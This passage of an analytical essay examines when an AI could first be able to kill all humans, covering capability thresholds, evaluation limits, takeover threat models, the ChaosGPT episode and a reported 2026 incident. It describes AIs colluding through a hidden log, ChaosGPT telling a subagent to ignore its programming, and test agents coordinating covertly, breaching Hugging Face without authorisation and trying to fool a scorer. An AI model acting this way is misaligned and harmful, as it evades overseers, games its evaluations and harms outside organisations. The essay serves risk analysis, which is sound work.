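He and Denkenberger give the example of a computer virus that contains some narrow AI. When they wrote, few computer systems could directly harm people, but they expected automation and the habit of connecting everyday machines to the internet to create many more. A later attack would therefore do more damage, even if the virus were no cleverer, because it could take over more machines capable of harming people. They thought the virus might cause human extinction if it reached billions of sophisticated robots with a good deal of autonomy.

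In the toy example, suppose that half of the growth (measured in powers of ten) comes from better AI and half from a world with more robots and cheaper biotechnology. A company publishes the weights of its model in year 6, when the chance of success is 1 in 10,000. The model never changes, but its chance of success still grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, every two years. It reaches 1 in 1,000 in year 10, 1 percent in year 14 and 50 percent in about year 21. Even if the company tested the model honestly in year 6 and found it well below the threshold, that finding is out of date by year 14, and nobody can recall the copies.

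Killing everyone could also become harder. In November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported OpenAI's statement that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla began to release fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, and proposed repairs. An older AI that relied on one of those flaws becomes weaker once the flaw is fixed. Better vaccines, or a rule that keeps robots from accepting remote updates, could have a similar effect.

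The decline Turchin expects is a tendency that people can work against. It is probably strongest where new machines spread faster than people secure them. Because the problem may get easier or harder over time, a claim about what a model could do needs a date as well as the model's name.

### Why nobody can test it directly

Evaluators can't test this capability by letting an AI try, because even a failed attempt could kill millions. A simulation is safer, but its designers have to specify how eight billion people, their governments and their other AI systems would respond, and those responses are most of what the evaluators want to find out.

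Even a perfect simulation would take a great many runs. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a single success, because

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

For 1 in 10 million, it would take about 30 million. The AI would also have to be trying its best every time.

Evaluators therefore test parts of the task, such as breaking into computers or planning laboratory work, and reason from the results. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate AI, that every benchmark result involves such reasoning. A score is evidence of a capability only if the evaluator already has a theory of what that capability consists of, and they found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. For extinction, the theory would have to cover how the parts combine,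 because an AI might pass four component tests and still be unable to combine those skills, or fail a test of a skill it doesn't need.

The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and surrounding software that evaluators use to get a model to perform. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks for agents than changing the model version did. The audit argues that a statement about what a model can do is only a statement about a test set-up if it leaves out the elicitation.

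Inability is harder to establish than ability. One success under fair conditions shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right prompt or tool. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence and now believed that the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" and "believe it meets" are different standards of proof. Here they gave dates 25 days apart, but the gap could be years for an ability that nobody can ever demonstrate safely.

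### The thresholds in use

Companies and lawmakers have set their thresholds much lower, at abilities and harms that people can test for, or at least recognise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities need stronger safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach its Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers.

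OpenAI has specified generous circumstances ("the right tools and access") but no probability. The ability matters for extinction mainly because it might help an AI take over physical systems through their software, which is part of one of RAND's four requirements. Breaking into a power company's network doesn't kill everyone who depends on it, and Astra's rating isn't evidence that it could survive without people or find the last survivors. The meaning of "Critical" may also change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

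Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups make new ones, with the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although without safeguards it could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources.

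Both thresholds concern the help an AI gives people, so an AI that only gives advice can cross them. CB-2 comes closest to extinction of the thresholds discussed here, but it still falls well short of it. If COVID-19 killed roughly 20 million people, it killed one person in 400. A weapon a hundred times as deadly would kill two billion people and leave six billion alive.

Laws in California and New York set their thresholds by casualties and property damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that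 the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a figure of 100 people, but lawmakers amended it in 2026 to match California's threshold.

| Threshold | What it takes to cross it | Distance from killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | 50 people are 1 in 160 million of humanity |
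| OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | No death toll in the test, and at most part of one of RAND's four requirements |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | People still have to make and use the weapon, and most of humanity could survive it |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Significant help with new weapons, potentially far worse than COVID-19 | A disaster 100 times as deadly as COVID-19 would leave about six billion people |

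An AI that has crossed every threshold in the table may still be far from able to kill all humans. The thresholds should come well before that point, because one set at extinction itself would leave no time to react. But they give early warning only if an AI has to cross them before it can kill everyone, and it might not have to. Each company threshold covers one field, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that several moderate abilities can add up to effective action when a system combines them. An AI that was very good at getting people to trust it, and fairly good at hacking and biology, could stay below both companies' thresholds in those two fields and still be more dangerous than a model that had crossed one.

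## Can there be a first one?

If several AIs could kill everyone together but none could do it alone, this would become possible on some date, but no single AI would be the first capable of it. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether there has to be a first critical try. He divided decisive strategic advantages into four kinds by how many AIs have to act and whether they have to act together.

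Counting AIs requires a rule for what counts as one AI. Roughly, Carlsmith treats copies and successors of a model as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. Ten thousand copies of a model that all work towards building the same dam are one agent. If each copy tries to get the dam named after itself, they are ten thousand agents, because their goals conflict. Models from two companies are two agents even if both work towards building the same dam, because they have separate histories.

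### Four kinds of advantage

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. A company's newest model might have one if it were three years ahead of its rivals' models, copies of it ran the company's data centres and robot factories, and no other AI were good enough to notice what they were doing. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent such an advantage, and may be able to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one AI. Power would have to stay spread among many people and systems, and defences would have to keep improving. This would be hard if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead.

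People would probably need other AIs to restrain a powerful AI. It may take a superhuman AI to defend a network against a superhuman hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work no person can follow. But AIs strong enough to restrain one another may also be strong enough to defeat humanity together. A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members can work together and would defeat humanity if they all did.

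Suppose one AI runs the world's power stations, another guards their network, and a third, made by a different company, watches both for misbehaviour. If one rebelled, the other two could stop it. However, all three can write in a maintenance log that no human reads, and they could use it to plan a joint attack. If an engineer deletes the log and the AIs have no other way to communicate, they can no longer plan an attack together, although each is as capable as before.

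Carlsmith suggests relying less on AI agents as guards and more on people, software that doesn't pursue goals, machines whose behaviour people can verify, and defences that are easier to build than to overcome. People could also try to keep the AIs from coordinating. He thinks this may be an important safeguard against AIs that are only somewhat better than humans, but difficult with far more capable ones that deal with each other in ways people can't understand. If AI development doesn't slow down, he thinks some group of AIs will probably have a coordination advantage eventually.

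AIs don't have to cooperate to disempower humanity. They have a correlation advantage if humanity would lose control once they all sought power in harmful ways within a certain period, even if they knew nothing of each other or were fighting each other. Carlsmith calls the advantage short-term or long-term depending on the length of the period.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Six companies have one AI each, and each AI could escape and seize data centres. Humanity can cope with three escaped AIs at a time but not four, and it takes two months to find and shut down each one. If a war breaks out and all six escape in the same week, humanity loses, so the six have a short-term correlation advantage. If they escaped six months apart, people would shut down each one before the next got out. But if shutting one down took three years, the first three would still be at large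 when the fourth escaped, 18 months after the first. The six would then also have a long-term correlation advantage.

Carlsmith thinks a short-term correlation advantage is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting the AIs' communications would not help prevent it. A war or a natural disaster might give many AIs a reason to grab power at the same time. One AI's attempt might also prompt others, if they saw that it had weakened people's defences, feared that a crackdown would reach them too, or wanted a share of the gains. He is more hopeful about preventing a long-term advantage, since people have more time to notice each attempt and regain control. If they can't prevent it, though, humanity could lose even if the AIs' attempts coincide only loosely.

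When several AIs all have to try, people are safer only if the AIs' choices are at least partly independent. Suppose each of the three power-station AIs has a 10 percent chance of being willing to attack. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is

0.1³ = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

If the companies trained their AIs the same way and one flaw in the training made all of them willing, the chance could be close to 10 percent, no better than with a single AI.

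### Whose date is it?

In the example of the six companies, humanity can cope as long as only three of the AIs exist, and the release of the fourth creates the danger. But the fourth may be the weakest of them, and shutting down any of the other three would also remove the danger. It therefore makes little sense to call the fourth "the first AI capable of killing all humans", just as it would make little sense to name the first soldier capable of a coup in an army that could overthrow its government.

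A single AI can be the first capable one only if it has a unilateral advantage. Even then, the line may be blurred, because each new model might have a slightly better chance of success than the one before. With coordination and correlation advantages, the date is when a population of AI systems becomes capable, which also depends on how those systems can communicate and how quickly people can stop them. A forecast of that date means that the AIs in the world at the time could defeat humanity if enough of them tried.

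Carlsmith notes that a lone AI can count as a group of one. The first group with a coordination advantage therefore can't come later than the first AI with a unilateral advantage, and it may come years earlier. A company could test each of its models separately, conclude correctly that none could kill everyone alone, and still be running a group of them that could.

Because his definitions include disempowerment, a population may reach one of these dates before it could cause extinction.

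### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that humanity would not survive failing at its first really dangerous attempt. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made a similar case about future systems in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On one of the book's web pages, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they answer no, and add that they don't know whether smarter-than-human AI is close or a decade away. On another, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for the international community to act.

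Their argument divides history into a "before", when people can learn from an AI's failures, and an "after", when a bad enough failure kills the observers. Whatever keeps AI safe afterwards has to work without having been tested under those conditions. Trusting an AI because it behaved well beforehand is risky, since it may have been biding its time like the cake-baking AI. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten. A thief might also handle the ten dollars honestly, knowing that only the billion is worth stealing.

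He takes several of his examples from engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers had planned for mistakes, but this one left the lander unable to receive a correction.

NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

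France did learn from the First World War, and built the Maginot Line to stop a sudden German attack. Its commanders expected an army to need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move up their own troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could rebuild its defences.

Yudkowsky grants that people can learn from weaker AIs, as NASA learned from earlier probes, but he denies that such learning gives anyone a second chance if it proves insufficient. He makes the same argument against the proposal that several superintelligent AIs could keep one another in check. Because everyone would die if the arrangement failed, he counts it as part of the one try. He also expects AIs that can bargain well with one another to reach a deal that leaves humans out.

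Yudkowsky's "after" begins when there is enough machine intelligence to kill everyone if it turned against them. That intelligence could belong to one system or to a thousand, so this argument doesn't depend on there being a first capable AI. It doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability either, because a gradual increase could still be too fast to respond to. German battalions crossed the border one after another, and France still could not rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

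### One try or many?

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* rejects the division into before and after. AI has improved continuously so far, and its skills are uneven, so they will pass the human level at different times. As AI improves, it will also help people get better at defence and at research on controlling it. The reviewer expects companies to give AIs the work of an intern, then of a manager, and perhaps eventually of a mayor, and thinks it unlikely that the AIs would all hide their aims perfectly along the way while still making mistakes at other tasks. On this view, humanity would have many chances and would fail only if it missed them all.

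The same reviewer accepts that AIs may one day be so deeply built into infrastructure that they could cause extinction if they all suddenly acted maliciously at once. This is nearly the same as Carlsmith's short-term correlation advantage. The reviewer and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that there will be a time when humanity can't survive if all its AIs turn against it together. They disagree about whether people will have seen enough failures by then to prevent this.

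In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that its claim of "one shot" depends on a very rapid leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on such a leap. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she explained that she was objecting to the book's claim that every current plan must fail. She was not claiming that gradual progress would keep everyone safe, and she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Lawfare's review of the book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that the argument leaves open.

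Other critics object to the word "first". If it refers to the first general AI, they say, the claim is probably false, because today's systems are already fairly general but far too weak to disempower anyone. Developers will have made many attempts to align general AI before any system, or all of them together, becomes more powerful than humanity. If "first try" instead means the last system people build before they lose power, the critics think "last try" would be a better name. They add that earlier AIs would probably do much of the research behind that system, so it is unclear how much of the try would be humanity's own.

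The critics are right that the critical system will come late in a long series. But it is the last try only if it goes wrong. If it goes well, developers may build a more powerful system, which will also be able to win if it tries. Suppose companies release 20 such systems over the years, each with an independent 2 percent chance of turning on humanity. The chance that all of them behave is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

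which leaves a one in three chance of disaster. The first critical try would account for only 2 percentage points of it, so a forecast that stops at the first one would miss most of the danger.

Carlsmith concedes that a critical try may be very likely to go well. People have got very hard things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising enough of the problem in conditions where they could survive mistakes. They can learn from AI failures that fall short of extinction, and might catch an AI attempting a takeover. Ordinary training might also never produce an AI that hides its aims until it can win. In that case the critical try would go well even if nobody had solved the problem, but it would be reckless to proceed without knowing this.

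The difficulty that remains after these concessions is that developers need an AI to turn down a real chance to take over, but they can't safely give it one to see what it does. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

He also points out that relying on an AI being unable to kill everyone can itself be a kind of critical try. If a company releases a model because tests suggest that it could not kill everyone, and the tests are wrong, the first critical try may have begun without anyone knowing.

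### Too late before any AI could win

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he tied the critical try too closely to strategic advantage. Suppose companies make misaligned AIs an essential part of the world economy in 2030 and discover in 2035 that they can no longer remove them. The fatal decision came in 2030, even if human armies could have defeated an AI coup at any time in between. One reader proposed defining a critical try as the start of any new process that has a significant chance of going badly, that people probably won't stop if it does, and that would then make disaster much more likely. People might be unable or unwilling to stop it. This definition doesn't require any AI or group of AIs to be able to win when the process starts.

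Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, had already argued that forecasters were trying to date the wrong event. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), he writes that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples of how it could come before AIs control anything:

- A company has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
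- Weak, specialised AIs make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress down or keep AI out of positions of power, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI developers will take the risk seriously.

In the persuasion example, the point of no return could come decades before the first extinction-capable AI. Someone who planned a career around the later date might finish their training long after it could be useful.

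Kokotajlo's date is hard to define because "too late" depends on who is acting and with what means. A government that could seize every large data centre in a week has a later point of no return than a campaigner who needs five years to build a movement. Kokotajlo means too late for people working to reduce AI risk, which narrows the range of dates somewhat. He also allows that control may be lost over several years, and that this may already have begun.

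*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any AI having to attempt a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. A government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies, and relies on machines to keep order, can ignore its voters and still function.

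The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing the law, and people with less money and political influence are less able to object. Anyone who refuses to use AI risks losing out to a competitor who uses it. Everyone involved may be acting sensibly, as in the handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

It would be hard to say when this happened. Suppose people make 95 percent of a country's important decisions at the start, and the share falls by 3 percentage points a year. It drops to half after 15 years and below a tenth after 29, but neither date is obviously when people lost control. That depends on when they could no longer have reversed the trend, which nobody would learn unless people tried to reverse it.

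A slow decline gives people time to notice, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about long-term correlation than about short-term. But people would have to correct it through elections, courts, markets and the press, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop responding to the public. If they are right, people could watch the whole decline and still be unable to reverse it.

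## Where does ChaosGPT belong in the timeline?

In April 2023 somebody told an AI agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity and posted a video of the result on YouTube. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* gave the episode its usual label. If the label is right, the first public attempt happened when no AI had a realistic chance of succeeding.

### What the agent did

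ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT with unusual instructions. Auto-GPT is a free program that turns a language model into an agent. The developer Toran Bruce Richards had released it on 30 March. The user types in a name, a character and some goals. The program sends these to the model, which returns a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a next step, such as a web search. The program carries out the step, saves what it finds in a file and calls the model again. Normally a person approves each step, but ChaosGPT's user switched on "continuous mode", which removes the approvals. The user did this despite a warning, reprinted in The Quint, that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

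The user described the character as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The full wording, printed by IFLScience, also gave the AI motives: it was to see humans as a threat to its survival and find chaos amusing. Accounts differ on which OpenAI model it used. IFLScience quotes the makers of Auto-GPT describing the program as driven by GPT-4, while The Decoder reported that this copy ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

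Most of what people know about the episode comes from the video and from Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, which Jason Koebler published on 7 April. The agent started by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then set up a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming and, when that didn't work, went back to searching by itself.

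ChaosGPT also posted on Twitter that humans were destructive and selfish and that it was committed to eliminating them. When Koebler wrote about it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. By the time IFLScience covered it, the account had more than 7,000 followers. IFLScience reported that its manipulation so far consisted of offering rewards to people who accepted its superiority.

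### Obedient to one person, disobedient to another

The definition of misalignment refers to what developers and users intend, so it is hard to apply when they want different things. *Misalignment or misuse?* has the same difficulty in its first approximation, which calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. ChaosGPT's user wanted it to act as a villain, and it did. OpenAI had trained its models to decline requests like this, so the agent was doing what its user intended but not what the model's developer intended.

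*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes misuse, in which a user deliberately instructs an AI to cause harm that the developer didn't want, from misalignment, in which the AI itself knowingly causes such harm. Read literally, the two overlap whenever an AI follows an order that it "knows" to be harmful, and Shah and colleagues accept that their categories are not exclusive. They separate them mainly by who the adversary is, because guarding against a bad user takes different measures from guarding against a bad AI. In the case of ChaosGPT, the adversary was the user. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise put ChaosGPT in their chapter on malicious use, although they also have a chapter on rogue AIs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats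 the case as blurring the line between accident and malicious use. It suggests that an assistant can behave in a misaligned way for "exogenous reasons", meaning reasons outside the assistant itself.

ChaosGPT was hostile because its user told it to be, and the hostility would have disappeared with the prompt. Auto-GPT's ordinary purpose was to develop business ideas, and nothing suggests that the same model would still have looked into the Tsar Bomba if its goal had been to sell garden furniture. The cake-baking AI, by contrast, keeps its unwanted aim whatever anyone asks it to do. The model behind ChaosGPT also failed to refuse, which OpenAI did not intend, but that is very different from having a murderous aim of its own.

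### A grid of hostility and ability

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and whether the cause was deliberate human action, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. He expected off-the-shelf software to which users would "just add goals", a description that fits Auto-GPT, released eight years later, fairly well. ChaosGPT belongs in his category of systems that someone deliberately makes dangerous after release. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which built on his scheme, gives the example of a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain in the same category.

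Yampolskiy's matrix classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous, but leaves out how much they could do. Ability matters at least as much for dating the first AI that could kill all humans, so the grid below includes both ability and the source of hostility.

| Source of hostility | Weak | Extinction-capable |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | ChaosGPT, 2023 | An obedient AI that could carry out an order to kill everyone |
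| Arising in training | Bing's chatbot, 2023 (with doubts) | The cake-baking AI, once it is strong enough to win |

The right-hand column contains no real systems, as far as anyone knows. The Bing example comes from an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). According to the piece, the chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, in 2023 that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Few people worried, because they knew it couldn't. The case is doubtful because the chatbot only made a threat and the conversation may have drawn it into a role, although nobody had given it a list of evil goals.

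Koebler contrasted ChaosGPT with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that kills everyone to use their atoms or resources for paperclips. Its instruction is harmless and the killing is a side effect, so it belongs in the bottom row. The top row is for cases in which a person asked for the harm.

Some cases fall between the rows. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker who reverses a plus or minus sign in the measure a medical AI is trying to maximise, so that it tries to cause as many cancers as possible. A person chose that harm, but it is now built into the system, and later users can't remove it by giving the system a harmless request. Someone with a model's weights could do something similar by training it further. The motive in such a case would come from a person but would remain in the system after that person was gone.

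The two rows need different safeguards. Better alignment with the developer's wishes would help with both, if it included refusing orders to kill people. Alignment with whatever the user wants would help only with the bottom row, and would make the top one worse. Yampolskiy thought AI that people make malevolent on purpose was the most dangerous kind, because its makers could deliberately include every other fault. ChaosGPT's user only typed five goals into somebody else's program.

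### What people took it to prove

Some people who discussed ChaosGPT in 2023 saw it as proof of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. It does show that a language model's knowledge of right and wrong doesn't stop it from working, in a limited way, towards a terrible goal. But the disputed part of the thesis concerns minds much more capable than ours, which ChaosGPT couldn't test. There was already better evidence for the thesis at the human level. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800.

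ChaosGPT is even weaker evidence that AIs tend to seek power. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that they would, because power is useful for nearly any goal. ChaosGPT did decide to gain influence over people first, as a more achievable step towards its other goals. But its user had given it dominance and control as goals, which is enough to explain its interest in them.

On a more deflating view, ChaosGPT was acting out a story. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of machines that want to destroy humanity, and the user had nearly written the character's lines. Much of what the agent did fits this view. It announced its plan on Twitter, and Futurism reported that one step was to write an article about destructive weapons. A competent conspirator would do neither. The Decoder noted that it meant to manipulate people only within the law. ChaosGPT might well fail the earlier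 test of whether an AI is really trying, in which case it is doubtful that it was even the first attempt.

The story explanation is only slightly reassuring, because an agent playing a murderer with real tools does whatever the role leads it to do, and a more capable model would play the part more competently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that ChaosGPT may have been a joke, but the agent would have run the same searches for a user who was serious.

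Hendrycks and colleagues saw the agent as an early member of a series. They called it "merely a warning" because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread, but they expected more capable successors. They also gave reasons to expect that many people would be willing to launch them, including some who would welcome AI as humanity's heir and some who would want revenge after losing their livelihoods to it. When many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause a disaster. Of the three interpretations, this one bears most directly on the date of extinction, because a long series of poor attempts could eventually succeed even if each is very likely to fail.

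### A thousand poor attempts

The earlier calculation for 69 attempts also works for a thousand. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

Given enough attempts, a system that almost anyone would call incapable could make extinction more likely than not. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment to make one, and they put that number at 30,000. Treating the chance as proportional is a good approximation while the total chance is small. Ten independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, give a total chance of almost exactly 1 percent. A thousand such attempts give 63 percent instead of 100, because simply adding the chances counts extinction more than once when several attempts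 would succeed.

Many attempts can also bring the likely date forward. In the earlier toy example, the best AI's chance of success reaches 50 percent in about year 13. Suppose people make 100 independent attempts a year, each with the best AI of the day. The chance that at least one has succeeded passes 50 percent shortly before year 10, when a single attempt still has only about a 0.8 percent chance. If we called an AI "capable" only at 50 percent, we would have to expect extinction about three years before the first capable AI. This is a strong reason to use a low threshold when many people can try.

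But real attempts would not be independent, because they would face the same obstacles. If no available AI can reach the people on remote islands, the thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. The table shows three situations in which a single attempt has, on average, the same 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

| Why one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
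|---|---|
| Each attempt depends on separate luck | 63% |
| There is a 1 in 100 chance that the world's defences have a gap, and each attempt then has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it | 1% |
| There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plan works, and it then works every time | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, most of the uncertainty is about the world, and repeating the attempt barely changes the answer. The 63 percent figure is close to a worst case for attempts of this quality.

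People also respond to failures. Suppose that after each failed attempt they improve their defences enough to make the next one 1 percent less likely to succeed than the last. The first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the second 0.99 in 1,000, and so on. Even if the outcomes were otherwise independent, the chance that any attempt ever succeeded would stay just under 10 percent, however many there were. But failures could also be followed by attempts that are more likely to succeed. A failed attack might damage hospitals and governments or show the next attacker what to avoid, and AI could be improving faster than the defences. If each attempt were 1 percent more likely to succeed than the last, disaster would become practically certain well before the thousandth attempt.

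### The first attempt and the first ability

This arithmetic does not strengthen the case for ChaosGPT, because its chance of killing all humans was effectively nil. If that chance had been 1 in a trillion, a million independent copies would together have had about a 1 in a million chance. ChaosGPT had the objective but met none of RAND's other three requirements. It controlled no physical systems and broadcast its plans. According to The Decoder, it also reached its model through OpenAI's official service, so the company could have stopped it by closing an account.

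The date of the episode therefore marks, at most, the first public attempt. Someone may have tried the same thing earlier without making a video, and people who count only serious attempts will want a later date. None of these dates helps predict when an AI will first be able to kill everyone, because ChaosGPT would have looked the same whether that happens in 2030, in 2090 or never.

The episode is better evidence of how soon someone would tell a widely available, obedient AI to kill everyone. Futurism, too, found the human motives more worrying than anything the agent had managed to do. The Quint dates the video to 5 April, six days after Auto-GPT's release. This is a single observation, and a person who does this as a joke with a harmless program might not do it with a dangerous one, though it would take only one person who would. If an AI capable of causing extinction were ever as easy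 to obtain and as obedient, it would be unwise to count on a long delay before someone tried to use it to kill everyone.

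## What have stronger but still limited systems done since?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the well-documented cases happened during tests of hacking skill. In such a test, evaluators tell a model to break into a target and reach a piece of data called a "flag". They switch off the filters that would normally block hacking so that they can see the model's full ability. The agents in these tests had therefore been told to attack something, but the organisations they broke into were not part of the test.

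### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from a test at OpenAI took over parts of its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

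The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files left in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

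The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but give the group information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Anyone who tested the model one copy at a time would have underestimated it, which is the problem Carlsmith raised about groups of AIs.

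OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not stop it. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. Nobody has explained why. Activity dropped, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on the 13th. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, and the responders on call had advised that there was no need to stop the test.

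On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator control over part of its own research systems. The next day the company connected them with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI stopped the test, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and the outside investigators give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task. But the agents believed the scoring program would also read a record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

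Some 700 agents attacked a company largely to get round a check that they wrongly believed existed. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

A shorter summary with the same title, by Greenblatt (2026), helps reconcile the two accounts. The most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to fool the scorer, but some hoped to find solutions, and others wanted passwords or equipment that the group could share. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result.

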